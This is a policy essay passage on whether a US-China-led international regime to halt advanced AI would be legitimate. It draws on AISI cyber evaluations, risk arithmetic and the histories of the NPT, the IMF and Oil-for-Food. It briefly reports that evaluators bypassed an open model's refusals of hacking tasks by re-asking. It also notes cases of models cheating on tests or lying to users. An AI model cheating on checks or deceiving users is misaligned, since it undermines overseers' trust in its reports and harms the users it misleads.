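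Hacking is one of the capabilities that worry governments most, and open-weight models' lag behind the frontier there is shrinking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tests models on 70 hacking tasks and in a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well on the tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, and got about as far in the network as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

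The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on a well-protected company, and they cover only hacking. But the tests show how little prevents people from misusing an open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other recent open model the institute tested, occasionally refused a task, and the researchers got past this by asking again. A full run in the simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with either Opus model.

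The developers of these strong open-weight models would be inside a regime led by the United States and China, so the models are not evidence of large outside risk. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both come from Chinese companies, as do most of the strong open-weight models in Epoch AI's data. The rest come from American companies such as OpenAI and Google. Outsiders benefit from these companies' work, but the two governments could stop that by ordering their own companies to keep new weights private, without threatening anyone abroad.

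So the powers can remove part of *o* at almost no risk of conflict, and they should not count that part as a benefit of coercing other countries. If half of an outside risk of 3 points came from weights that American and Chinese companies publish, a domestic rule could remove up to 1.5 points. The case for suppressing projects abroad would then depend on how much it reduced the other 1.5 points. At the same *r*, suppression would remove one point of that risk and add one point of conflict risk, for no net reduction.

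A ban on releasing weights would also harm people who use open models. AISI points out that they can run these models privately, adapt them to their own needs, and rely on them because no provider can change or withdraw them. The ban would avoid violence but deepen the dependence on American and Chinese suppliers that the bridge powers are trying to escape. It would also come too late for models already released, since nobody can recall the copies.

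Outsiders could also train their own models. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The model scored 148 on the index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, which was released less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 11 times as many, but labels that estimate speculative. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer could perform as many operations as Moonshot used in about three days at full capacity, and in somewhat longer in practice. Enough computing power to come close to the leaders is therefore available outside the two countries. Outsiders mostly lack the people and the know-how, and both can move to other countries.

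### Evidence on the powers' own projects

The most capable models are closed, so any danger that depends on being the most capable comes first from the companies that build them. AISI says that closed models have consistently led its hacking tests since it began tracking them in 2023. In April 2026, two of them, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps it has seen. AISI does not know whether open models will repeat those jumps. Both companies are American, and an exempt-powers regime would leave them alone.

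There is also evidence that developers do not fully control their models. Scher and colleagues cite cases in which models cheated on tests or lied to users even though the developers had tried to prevent it. These cases do not prove that a much more powerful system would turn against people, but the companies with the strongest models would be the first to find out whether it would.

Another argument for a large *g* is based on the dangers of the race itself. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume, as people who want the United States to race do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, including a way to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If so, those rivals have the motive for sabotage that MAIM relies on, and one of them might risk a limited strike in the hope that it would not lead to nuclear war. The advantage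 would be decisive only if superintelligence improved extremely fast, since otherwise other states could keep up. But people are most likely to lose control of it when it improves that fast, and a race leaves little time for precautions. If the builders kept control, they would hold so much power at home that democracy might not survive.

Katzke and Futerman's argument shows that anyone who thinks superintelligence is important enough to race for should also think the race very dangerous. It doesn't establish that *g* is large, because they don't defend the assumptions they borrow. But it is still a problem for the leaders of an exempt-powers regime, who would presumably keep building because they thought the prize was enormous.

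The same argument affects *c*. Ending the race between the United States and China would remove a reason for them to fight, so an equal-limits regime might lower the overall risk of war, in which case *c* would be negative. An exempt-powers regime would leave that reason in place and add new ones. Russia, which Katzke and Futerman name among the states that might strike first, has nuclear weapons. It would be outside the coalition while two governments built something that could disarm it and forbade it to do the same.

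The comparison also depends on the kind of catastrophe. If the main danger is losing control of a superintelligent system, the leading companies are the main concern, and *g* probably exceeds *o*. If the main danger is a terrorist using AI to make a virus, a model several months behind the leaders might be enough, and *o* could be larger. An exempt-powers arrangement looks much better against the second danger, which is the one Hendrycks and colleagues addressed when they proposed denying chips and weights to "rogue actors". But a case for denying these to terrorists does not justify stopping a state such as Brazil from training a large model.

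Experts disagree widely about the size of the total risk. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at everything, while most put it lower. The ten points in the example are within the range of serious opinion but are not an agreed figure.

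### The alternatives

Without a regime, governments would still harden computer networks, stockpile vaccines and regulate their own companies. The lag that AISI measures helps them, because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models four to seven months to prepare before similar capabilities become freely available. Scher and colleagues doubt that this can be enough, since some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, are much cheaper than any defence against them. They may be right about pathogens. Their argument is weaker for hacking, because software companies can repair a flaw once they know about it, though they would have little time to repair everything.

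**A universal agency.** This body would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency. Every state would have a say, and the inspectors would answer to all of them. No government has created one for AI. Donald Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes one unlikely for now, but this is another case of the burned-bridge problem, so American reluctance should not count in the coalition's favour.

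Delay is a better objection. Suppose the 10 points of risk were spread evenly over ten years, the powers could start an equal-limits regime after two years, and a universal agency needed five. Total risk would then be 8 points with the agency and 5.7 with the equal-limits regime. The transition cost here is the risk that accumulates during negotiations. People who expect superintelligence soon will give this cost much more weight than people who expect it in 2050.

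A coalition that began with two members but had to admit others by fixed dates might do better than either. It could start as quickly as the one in the MIRI draft and would probably cause less resentment, which would lower *c*. The MIRI draft lets the Council decide whom to admit so that the agreement stays easy to amend. That flexibility is useful if the technology moves quickly, but the founders could keep most of it by giving new members votes without vetoes.

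**Shared control of computing power.** Some people propose that states build the most advanced AI together instead of halting it. An international body might keep most of the world's leading chips in a few supervised sites, let members use its models for approved purposes, and give some minority of the members, say a third, the power to switch the chips off. No member could pull ahead of the others, which would remove much of the pressure to cut corners on safety. Everyone could also share the benefits.

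On MIRI's premises, a single shared project is no improvement, because even a careful project could kill everyone just as surely. On less pessimistic premises it might be the best option, but it would also be the hardest to reach, because the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and would have to give up the most. A body that controlled most of the world's chips might also abuse them, so the off-switch would have to work.

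**The UN's panel and dialogue.** In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientific experts to assess evidence about AI. It also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all states can exchange views, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both are feasible, since they already exist, but neither can inspect a data centre or forbid a training run, so their direct effect on risk is close to zero.

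They would still be better than an exempt-powers regime whose conflict risk outweighed what it prevented, because they would do no harm. But they mostly complement the other options. Comparing regimes requires estimates of *g* and *o*, which at present would come from the same governments that would run the coalition. A panel of scientists from many countries could make those estimates more credible, particularly if it told the powers that most of the danger was in their own laboratories.

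The feasibility of equal limits depends on whether the powers would trust each other to keep them. Katzke and Futerman describe their situation as a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, both sides most prefer that neither races, and each races only for fear that the other will. If they are right, good inspections could be enough to sustain the limits. They expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI work. That seems optimistic, since the same chips can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first. That is intrusive, but a government that would not accept it from a rival can hardly justify demanding it of a country like Indonesia.

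### Benefit for whom

Karlsson Schaffer complains that Buchanan and Keohane never say whose benefit counts. For example, an international regime against irregular migration might suit the governments of both rich and poor countries while harming the migrants, and a different regime might reverse the gains and losses. He also inserts the word "states" wherever the summary of their 2006 argument leaves out who benefits. The argument then says that institutions provide states with goods and that this gives individuals a reason not to interfere, though it is not obvious why it should. He suspects that the benefit that really counts is benefit to states, or even to great powers.

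The objection has force against a trade body, because a government can collect the gains while its citizens bear the losses. It has less force against a regime that prevents human extinction. A programmer in Nairobi benefits from not being killed by a superintelligence whatever her government thinks, and her government cannot keep that benefit for itself. Buchanan and Keohane's concern for the fundamental interests of all persons clearly implies that we should count people here, and count them equally.

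Even if everyone counts equally, an average gain in safety is not enough. In the invented figures, an exempt-powers regime removes two points of outside risk for everyone and adds one point of conflict risk on average. If all the conflict falls on the third of the world's people who live in countries whose projects the powers attack, those people face three extra points of risk and gain two. The regime then makes the people it coerces one point less safe than they would be without it. Everyone else is two points safer, so the average still improves by one point.

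Under equal limits, the same third of the world would gain 6.7 points and lose three. They could still reasonably complain about bearing more of the danger than others, but they would be better off than without the regime. This matters for whether they have a reason to comply, since it is hard to tell people in Jakarta that making people in Ohio safer is a reason to obey a body that endangers them.

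An exemption would also give the powers benefits unrelated to safety, since they would have the best AI and everyone else would have to buy it from them. Buchanan and Keohane mention the familiar complaint that rich members take an unjustifiably large share of what institutions provide, but they leave it to continuing public argument because they think people disagree too much about fairness to build an answer into the test. That may be right for the WTO, whose poorer members have at least joined, but it offers little answer to a country that never joined the coalition.

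People who agree to count everybody equally may still disagree about the size of the danger. If *r* is two-thirds and *c* is one point, an equal-limits regime does more good than no regime only if the total risk exceeds 1.5 points. A government that believes the risk is one in a thousand will therefore conclude, correctly by its own figures, that the regime makes the world more dangerous. An exempt-powers regime is harder to justify, because the risk from outside projects alone must exceed 1.5 points.

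Better evidence on how advanced systems behave could bring these estimates closer together, but it would not end the argument. Two governments might agree that a halt would cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points and delay malaria treatments by a decade, and still disagree about whether to support it, because malaria kills thousands of children every year in one of their countries.

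## Institutional integrity: whether the regime would keep to its own rules and aims

A government that expects a halt to do more good than harm still has to decide whether the great powers would carry it out as promised. Buchanan and Keohane's condition of institutional integrity addresses this question. An institution fails the condition if there is a pattern of egregious disparity between what it does and the procedures or major goals it has declared, or if its practices or procedures predictably undermine the goals that justify its existence.

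An occasional lapse is not enough for an institution to fail on conduct. If inspectors missed one American data centre because of a snowstorm, that would show little, but missing American data centres every year would be a pattern. An institution can fail on design without any misconduct. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the UN Security Council, which now counts stopping mass violations of human rights among its chief goals. If its decision procedure makes it unable to stop them, that counts against its legitimacy even if every ambassador follows the rules.

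Integrity concerns whether people can expect an institution to keep doing good, whereas comparative benefit concerns how much good it does now. When an institution fails on integrity, Buchanan and Keohane infer that its key officials are either untrustworthy or grossly incompetent, and that it has no way of correcting them. An institution with integrity gives people reason to think it will stay effective even if its goals change. This matters a great deal for an AI regime because its rules would have to change. A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would become too loose as algorithms improved, so a country that signed would be accepting later limits that nobody had yet chosen.

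### Oil-for-Food: a useful programme that broke its own rules

The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme shows that an institution can do a lot of good and still fail on integrity. From 1996, buyers of Iraqi oil paid into an account the UN controlled, and Iraq could spend the money only on humanitarian goods and other purposes the Security Council allowed. Iraq chose its own customers and suppliers, a concession the UN made to get Saddam Hussein's agreement.

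The Independent Inquiry Committee, led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reported in *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) that Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of goods from 3,614. From 2000 to 2002 Iraq demanded illegal surcharges, generally of 10 to 30 cents a barrel. It also made suppliers of goods pay kickbacks, usually of about 10 per cent, and many raised their prices to recover the cost from the UN account. The committee found surcharges on the contracts of 139 oil buyers and kickbacks on those of 2,253 suppliers, over half of each group. Iraq received about $1.8 billion from the surcharges and kickbacks.

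Buchanan and Keohane write that more than half the companies made illicit payments. The committee noted more cautiously that an illicit payment on a company's contract does not prove that the company made it or knew about it, since an agent might have paid.

Saddam's corruption was not in itself a failure of integrity by the UN, because the sanctions were meant to restrain him. Buchanan and Keohane consider the most damning charge to be that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's own accountability procedures. In an earlier report, available on ReliefWeb, the inquiry found that the Secretary-General and his deputy failed to make sure that critical evidence reached the Council and its sanctions committee. The official who ran the programme was secretly profiting from Iraqi oil.

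The largest breach of the sanctions happened outside the programme. Volcker told a US Senate subcommittee that illegal trade with Jordan, Turkey and Syria exceeded $8 billion during the programme's years (*Briefing by Paul A. Volcker*, 2005). The Security Council, and specifically the United States, knew about this trade and did nothing, which he called "a willful closing of eyes". He also told the Security Council that the member states and the Council itself shared the responsibility with the UN's staff (UN News, *No single nation can match UN; credibility must be restored, says Volcker*, 2005).

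The programme nevertheless achieved much of its purpose. Volcker told another Senate committee that Iraqis' diets had recovered to a minimal sustainable level, that the country had avoided a medical catastrophe and that the sanctions had held. A defender could reasonably argue that the programme met the condition of comparative benefit, at least if nobody could have persuaded Saddam to accept a cleaner one. But Volcker thought that the UN had lost the credibility it would need for large tasks.

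A regime that controlled AI chips could repeat some of these mistakes. Oil traders began adding a standard clause to their contracts stating that the seller had paid no surcharge, although nearly everyone in the market knew that nobody could buy Iraqi oil without paying one. A chip dealer's promise not to resell to a banned project could become equally meaningless. Volcker also criticised the Council for keeping some administrative powers instead of delegating them clearly, which let everyone evade responsibility. The MIRI draft has a similar weakness, because it divides power among the technical body, the Executive Council and members acting alone. If a dangerous project slipped through, each could blame the others.

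### How the IMF treated borrowers with powerful friends

Institutions can also lose integrity when their leading members bend the rules for friends. The International Monetary Fund lends to countries in financial trouble in instalments, and suspends the loan if the borrower misses agreed targets. Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to study what determined the length of a suspension.

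Stone tested two rival explanations for lax enforcement. One was that IMF staff like to lend because lending justifies their budget. If so, enforcement should be strictest where the rich countries that fund the IMF care most and so watch the staff closely. The other was that the rich countries interfere, in which case enforcement should be weakest in those same places. Stone measured a borrower's influence by how much American aid it received, how closely it voted with the United States and France at the UN, and whether it belonged to the Commonwealth or the CFA Franc Zone, a group of mostly former French colonies whose currency France guarantees. He controlled for economic policy and domestic politics.

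The results support the interference explanation. Stone's best estimate is that membership of the CFA zone shortened a suspension by almost 17 months and membership of the Commonwealth by a year. The countries that received the least American aid waited almost 24 months on average, while those that received the most waited less than six. The IMF followed fairly technical criteria when it suspended lending, and politics mattered mainly when its board decided whether to resume. For example, a sharp fall in a country's central bank reserves made a suspension more likely, but had no significant effect on how long it lasted.

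Stone thinks the rich countries value strict enforcement in general but are reluctant to enforce conditions in each particular case, because cutting off an ally might destabilise it. Borrowers with patrons know this and break their conditions more often. As a remedy, Stone proposed making the IMF more independent of its leading members.

The estimates are rough. The effect of Commonwealth membership could be anything from two weeks to two years, and countries in the CFA zone might have had other qualities that the IMF rewarded. In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, Stone later found that American influence softened loan conditions only for important countries that were vulnerable enough to call on it, and that the IMF had broad authority in ordinary cases. This makes the IMF look better, but it offers little reassurance about an AI regime, where the important cases matter most.

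### The nuclear bargain

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, provides the longest record relevant to a great-power AI regime. It allows five states (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) to keep nuclear weapons, but Article VI commits them to pursue disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. These exempt powers therefore promised to work towards ending their own exemption, and their integrity depends largely on whether they have kept that promise.

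Their defenders can point out that Article VI obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith but sets no deadline. They can also point to the fall in nuclear warheads. The world had about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI counted 12,241 in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The United States and Russia held ninety per cent of those, so the states with the largest arsenals had made most of the cuts.

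Critics reply that the cuts have stopped. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, leaving them without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, published by the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, concludes that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the duty includes bringing negotiations on disarmament to a conclusion, so the five could not satisfy it with endless talks.

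The parties review the treaty about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Negotiators had already removed a call for Washington and Moscow to start talks on a successor to their expired treaty. The president of the conference called the failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Russia's foreign ministry did not consider the lack of a document a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026).

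Sources also disagree about how much the failure reveals about disarmament. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes it to a single regional issue, Iran, and notes that regional issues also caused the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) contrasts it with 2022, when Russia alone blocked agreement, because this time the five nuclear powers were divided among themselves. Both accounts may be right, since the powers' disagreements included Iran. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, found the parties still divided over disarmament and over preventing the spread of weapons.

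The five nuclear powers kept part of their promise, but late. Global arsenals grew for about fifteen years after the treaty came into force, then shrank for decades, and now some states are expanding theirs. This record is probably not bad enough to show that the promise was a fraud from the beginning. But it gives other countries good reason to be wary of a similar promise about AI, since they would give up their own projects immediately while the powers only promised to restrain themselves later.

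The treatment of India also raises doubt about whether the rules were the same for everyone. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1992 they agreed to sell reactors and fuel to countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers only if those countries accepted international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India never accepted this condition and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in September 2008 the group exempted it at the urging of the United States.

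Supporters, including Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, argued that the deal would bring India closer to the nonproliferation system, because India had agreed to open more of its civilian reactors to inspectors and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. Critics objected that India was getting a benefit that other countries had earned by giving up nuclear weapons. Pakistan wanted a similar deal, but the United States refused.

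The group's conduct is hard to fault, because its members changed the rule by consensus, as their procedures allowed. The critics could argue that the design was at fault, because the waiver gave holdouts a reason to wait until a great power needed them. No new state has built nuclear weapons since 2008, however, so the waiver has not visibly defeated the group's main goal. But other countries learned that the group would waive a strict rule for a useful enough partner.

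### Would the powers obey their own limits?

If the regime exempts the great powers, they have no limits on their own AI to break. If it binds them to equal limits, the history of arms control suggests they would obey the ones a rival could check. The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections, and then secretly violated it with an enormous germ-weapons programme. The United States and Russia both met the limits of the New START treaty by its 2018 deadline, while they were inspecting each other's bases.

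Under the inspections in the MIRI draft, a government that wanted to train a forbidden model would have to hide thousands of chips from rival inspectors, who would have a strong motive to find them. Hiding forty researchers working on better algorithms would be much easier, so the powers would be more likely to break the research ban than the compute limits. Rival inspectors would also not help if both governments wanted to loosen the limits.

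The powers could do that without breaking any rule. Suppose they agreed in the Executive Council that "supervised safety research" at a few American and Chinese sites could use up to 10²⁵ operations. They would have followed the regime's procedures for amending it, much as the suppliers did for India, but they would have begun to turn equal limits into an exemption for themselves. The regime could instead apply any relaxation to every party, or require most parties to approve it, though a vote would slow the Council, which Scher and colleagues want to act quickly.

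### Would friends and rivals get the same treatment?

Stone's findings suggest that the technical body would detect violations fairly impartially but that the Council would punish them selectively. The draft's voting rules would make this worse. Suppose ten countries train models above the ceiling, four of them close to the United States, four close to China and two close to neither. If a penalty needs the consent of both powers, each can block penalties against the countries close to it, and only the two unaligned countries would be punished. The regime would then fail because of its design, even if the inspectors and the Council followed every procedure.

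A defender could reply that the great powers would not spare an ally whose project endangered them too. The IMF's patrons risked some money and reputation by indulging their friends, whereas an American government that really believed in the danger would be risking American lives. This is a good argument about projects that look plainly dangerous. It is weaker for the much larger number that would break the ceiling without alarming anyone, such as a weather model slightly over the limit. With these projects, the powers could be lenient to friends and strict with others at no obvious risk to themselves, and each exception would make the next one harder to refuse.

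A different voting rule would help the regime enforce its rules against the powers' allies. Since 1995, WTO rulings have taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. If the AI regime imposed penalties automatically and needed both powers' consent to lift them, an American ally could not escape a penalty without China's agreement. The regime would also need published criteria for ending a penalty, or China could keep the ally under sanctions indefinitely. Even with a good rule, a great power may still find a way to block enforcement. The United States has blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has not functioned since 2019, so losing governments can now stall a ruling by appealing.

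### Would the aim drift from safety to market advantage?

Chips are unusually tempting to control because they matter for both safety and wealth. Hendrycks and colleagues combine a plan to keep AI from terrorists with a plan to make states more competitive, and want to ensure that "the broader Western world remains at the forefront". They also expect that possession of advanced AI chips may come to define a nation's power. A government following their strategy could use chip controls for both purposes without hypocrisy, since the strategy openly includes both. But a country refused chips could not easily tell which purpose the refusal served.

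Recent American policy shows how the purposes can mix. In April 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, citing national security. In August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent. If the chips endangered American security, taking a share of the sales would not reduce the danger. The administration's defenders might say that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips was itself a security goal, but that is a different goal from preventing a catastrophe.

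By contrast, the November 2026 rule on chip shipments to Brazil and four other countries tightened controls, but it exempted American companies. Safety could explain the exemption, since the American government can supervise American companies more easily than Brazilian ones, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage in Brazil. One way to tell the motives apart would be to see whether the United States would license a Brazilian company that offered to accept the same supervision as its American competitors. If it still refused, safety would be a poor explanation for the exemption.

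Beijing also mixes security with bargaining. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare-earth exports, citing national security. Within weeks it suspended them for a year as part of a trade truce with Washington.

A joint regime might behave differently. The American controls were partly about competition with China from the start, so the government was not betraying a pure safety goal. Two powers that had to agree on every decision might also restrain each other's commercial motives, though they might find one they shared, such as keeping third countries as customers. At most, the evidence supports a forecast that governments that control a valuable technology will sell exceptions to their controls unless something stops them.

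The American and Chinese governments have not stated, since September 2026, a common danger that would justify restraining anyone else, so their statements would not stop them from departing from a regime's aims. A regime that grew out of their talks might begin with aims so vague that nobody could show it had abandoned them.

Buchanan and Keohane expect institutions to revise their goals, so changing an aim is not always a breach of integrity. A regime founded to prevent human extinction might reasonably take on preventing AI-assisted terrorism as well. Before acting on the new goal, it should announce it, give its reasons, and let the countries it restricts object. If it still claimed to be preventing extinction while using its inspections to protect its members' cloud companies, it would have the disparity between declared and actual goals that the condition forbids.

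### A regime that admits it wants to stay ahead

The great powers could avoid these accusations by promising less. Their charter could declare that the regime's purpose is to preserve the members' lead in AI. The members would then keep building advanced systems, deny chips to competitors, and grant exceptions to friends who pay for them, all under published rules that they follow exactly.

This regime would meet the integrity condition, since its conduct would match its declared procedures and goals, and its practices would advance its purpose. But a country required to shut down a laboratory would have no moral reason to obey, because the regime would not claim to be protecting it from anything. The regime could not justify force either, since on Adams's account force requires a morally mandatory goal.

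The condition has this gap because it measures an institution against its own declarations, and modest or selfish declarations are easier to live up to. An institution that aimed at safety but occasionally favoured its friends would do worse on integrity than the candid cartel, yet outsiders would have more reason to support it. Buchanan and Keohane can still reject the cartel, because it would probably fail on comparative benefit and because they want outsiders to be able to contest an institution's goals as well as its honesty in pursuing them.

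An openly self-interested charter would also have a practical drawback. The five nuclear powers would have a cleaner record today if they had never promised to pursue disarmament. But the states without nuclear weapons pressed for that promise, which became Article VI, when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, and many might not have joined without it. Countries that the great powers asked to give up advanced AI would probably want a promise too, and an openly self-interested charter could not give them one.

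## Accountability to those outside the regime

The coalition's officials would know whether their inspectors had skipped an American data centre or their agents had wrecked the wrong laboratory. People in Jakarta would usually have to take their word for it. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want institutions to answer to outsiders, and they divide accountability into three parts: standards that officials must meet, information that lets someone compare their conduct with those standards, and a way to penalize them when they fall short. They call the people or bodies entitled to hold officials to account in this way accountability holders. Information and penalties are both needed, since a court that could not see the coalition's files would be guessing when it imposed a fine, and a newspaper that saw them would have no power to impose one.

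Buchanan and Keohane think most global institutions are accountable to the wrong people, rather than unaccountable, as critics often complain. The World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donor countries, so it has to act in their interests wherever they agree. This does not ensure that people in the borrowing countries, who live with the results of its loans, have a say. Making the Bank more accountable to its donors might only entrench this problem.

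The MIRI coalition would have the same fault, because its technical body would answer only to the United States and China, through the Executive Council. A company in Jakarta that lost its chips because of an inspector's mistake would have to rely on one of those two governments to take up its case.

### Who sets the terms

Buchanan and Keohane call accountability narrow if nobody can contest which standards apply, who the accountability holders are or whose interests they represent. Broad accountability includes a way to revise these terms.

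Suppose the Council judges its inspectors by how many unlicensed clusters of chips they find. Under narrow accountability, it can ask why they found only six last year. Under broad accountability, Kenya's health ministry could argue that the inspectors should also answer for mistakes in which hospitals lost computers, and that a Kenyan should be among the people judging them. The coalition would not have to agree, but it would need a procedure for considering the argument and would have to be open to accepting it.

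Kenya could not make that argument without information, so broad accountability depends on broad transparency. The coalition would have to give its information and reasons to everyone who may contest its terms, including people it does not recognise as accountability holders. Releasing documents is not enough even for narrow accountability. According to Buchanan and Keohane, the information must be affordable to obtain, someone must organise and interpret it, it must reach the accountability holders, and they must have a motive to use it. An uninterpreted spreadsheet of 40,000 chip serial numbers, for example, would be nearly useless to the Kenyan ministry.

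Officials must also publicly justify their more controversial policies, in time for critics to respond. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the "notice and comment" procedure from domestic law, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers objections before adopting it. A coalition that wanted to lower its training ceiling could publish its reasons and accept comments for ninety days. It might have to freeze new runs above the proposed ceiling in the meantime, since developers would otherwise rush to finish them.

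### What a refusal reveals

Outsiders often cannot tell directly whether an institution is breaking its own rules or whether another one would do more good. They can much more easily tell whether it answers questions, so Buchanan and Keohane treat openness as a proxy for the three substantive conditions. If an institution persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it, that alone creates a presumption that it is illegitimate.

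They compare this to buying a used car, an example from the economist George Akerlof. If the seller refuses to let a competent mechanic examine the car, the buyer can reasonably infer that something is wrong with it, because a seller with a good car would normally welcome the examination.

Outsiders also have an advantage because officials do not know everything that outsiders collectively know. One group might study satellite photographs of power lines, another might interview former inspectors, and a third might read shipping records. Somebody could combine their findings into a damaging story at any time. Buchanan and Keohane call the result "productive uncertainty", because officials who cannot predict when this will happen have a reason to behave well.

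Openness can also do harm. Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist David Stasavage, who argues that public negotiations encourage representatives to posture, which makes a breakdown more likely. They still want a very strong but rebuttable presumption in favour of openness, because better public discussion can correct the harms of too much transparency, while the public cannot respond to what officials do in secret.

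### Secrets with a good excuse

The regime would have better reasons for secrecy than a car seller. The one Scher and colleagues propose would rely partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find hidden chips. If the coalition explained how it had found 500 processors in a warehouse, the next smuggler would hide chips better, and any whistleblower who had helped might go to prison.

Publishing the evidence may also be dangerous. If a laboratory discovered how to train a very capable model with a tenth of the usual computation, the coalition would have to publish enough about the method for other people to try it in order to prove this to the world. Announcing sabotage beforehand would also let the developer copy its files and move them elsewhere.

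These excuses weaken the inference in the used-car case. Suppose outsiders think a regime is equally likely to be honest or abusive, and that an abusive one would always refuse to show its evidence. If an honest regime would refuse one time in ten, a refusal raises the probability of abuse from 50 to 91 per cent. If an honest regime would refuse nine times in ten, a refusal raises it only to 53 per cent. An abusive regime would benefit if honest regimes often refused, because its own refusals would look much like theirs.

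An honest regime could show its evidence to independent reviewers with security clearance, and would rarely have a good reason to refuse them. Refusing them is therefore stronger evidence against a regime than keeping secrets from the public. The presumption of illegitimacy could apply to a regime that withholds evidence from such reviewers or does not allow any to exist. This standard is less demanding than Buchanan and Keohane's broad transparency, but it requires the public to trust the reviewers.

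Many secrets also lose their value with time. The coordinates of a planned strike matter until the strike, while an informant's name may matter for the rest of her life. A disclosure schedule might look like this:

| Information | The accused project | Cleared reviewers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and the reasons for them | Before they take effect | Before they take effect | Before they take effect |
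| What the project is accused of | Before any irreversible action | Before any action | When the case ends |
| Informants and intercepted messages | Summary only | Before any action | When nobody is at risk |
| A dangerous training method | Already known to the project | Before any action | General description only |
| Timing of a strike | Hours before, so that people can leave | Before any action | Afterwards |
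| Mistakes, deaths and compensation | At once | At once | At once |

The case in the fourth row is easier than it looks, because if the laboratory invented the method, the coalition reveals nothing new by discussing it with the laboratory's engineers.

The coalition could also publish how many projects it had accused, how many accusations its reviewers upheld, how long penalties lasted, and which countries they fell on, all without exposing anyone. Stone could detect the IMF's favouritism because he had detailed figures on its lending. With similar figures, a researcher in Nairobi could test, without reading any intercepted messages, whether the coalition treated American and Chinese allies more leniently.

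### Review before and after the use of force

Before they wrote the 2006 standard, Buchanan and Keohane worked on a similar problem in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), which discusses military action against harm that is neither happening nor imminent. Bombing a half-built data centre would usually fit that description.

Under their proposal, a state that wanted to attack would first make a contract with a diverse group of states. It would present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree in advance to let an impartial body evaluate afterwards whether its claims had been accurate and its use of force proportionate. States that had opposed the action would also have to answer for their claims, and either side could face sanctions.

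This is considerably stricter than Article 51 of the UN Charter, which requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report it to the Security Council. As Buchanan and Keohane point out, the state reports on itself, and the article sets no criteria for judging the report and no consequences for a bad one.

Two details of the proposal would make it harder for a strong state to cheat. Such a state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so it could be required to place assets in escrow with a third party before it acted. The 1981 agreements that ended the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran used escrow. A permanent member of the Council might also veto the report on its own war. The Council could prevent this by deciding beforehand that votes on the reviewers, their report and any penalties are procedural, because a procedural vote needs only nine of the fifteen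 members and cannot be vetoed.

If the Council blocked an attack, the states that wanted it could take their case to a coalition of democracies, which would have its own reviews. Such a coalition would not suit a regime led partly by China. Buchanan and Keohane later preferred to supplement the Council with agreements in which states consent in advance to intervention under explicit conditions (*Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, 2011). Indonesia might agree, for example, that inspectors could seal a large cluster on its territory if an independent panel found a forbidden training run there. Governments that planned to break the rules would be the least likely to sign.

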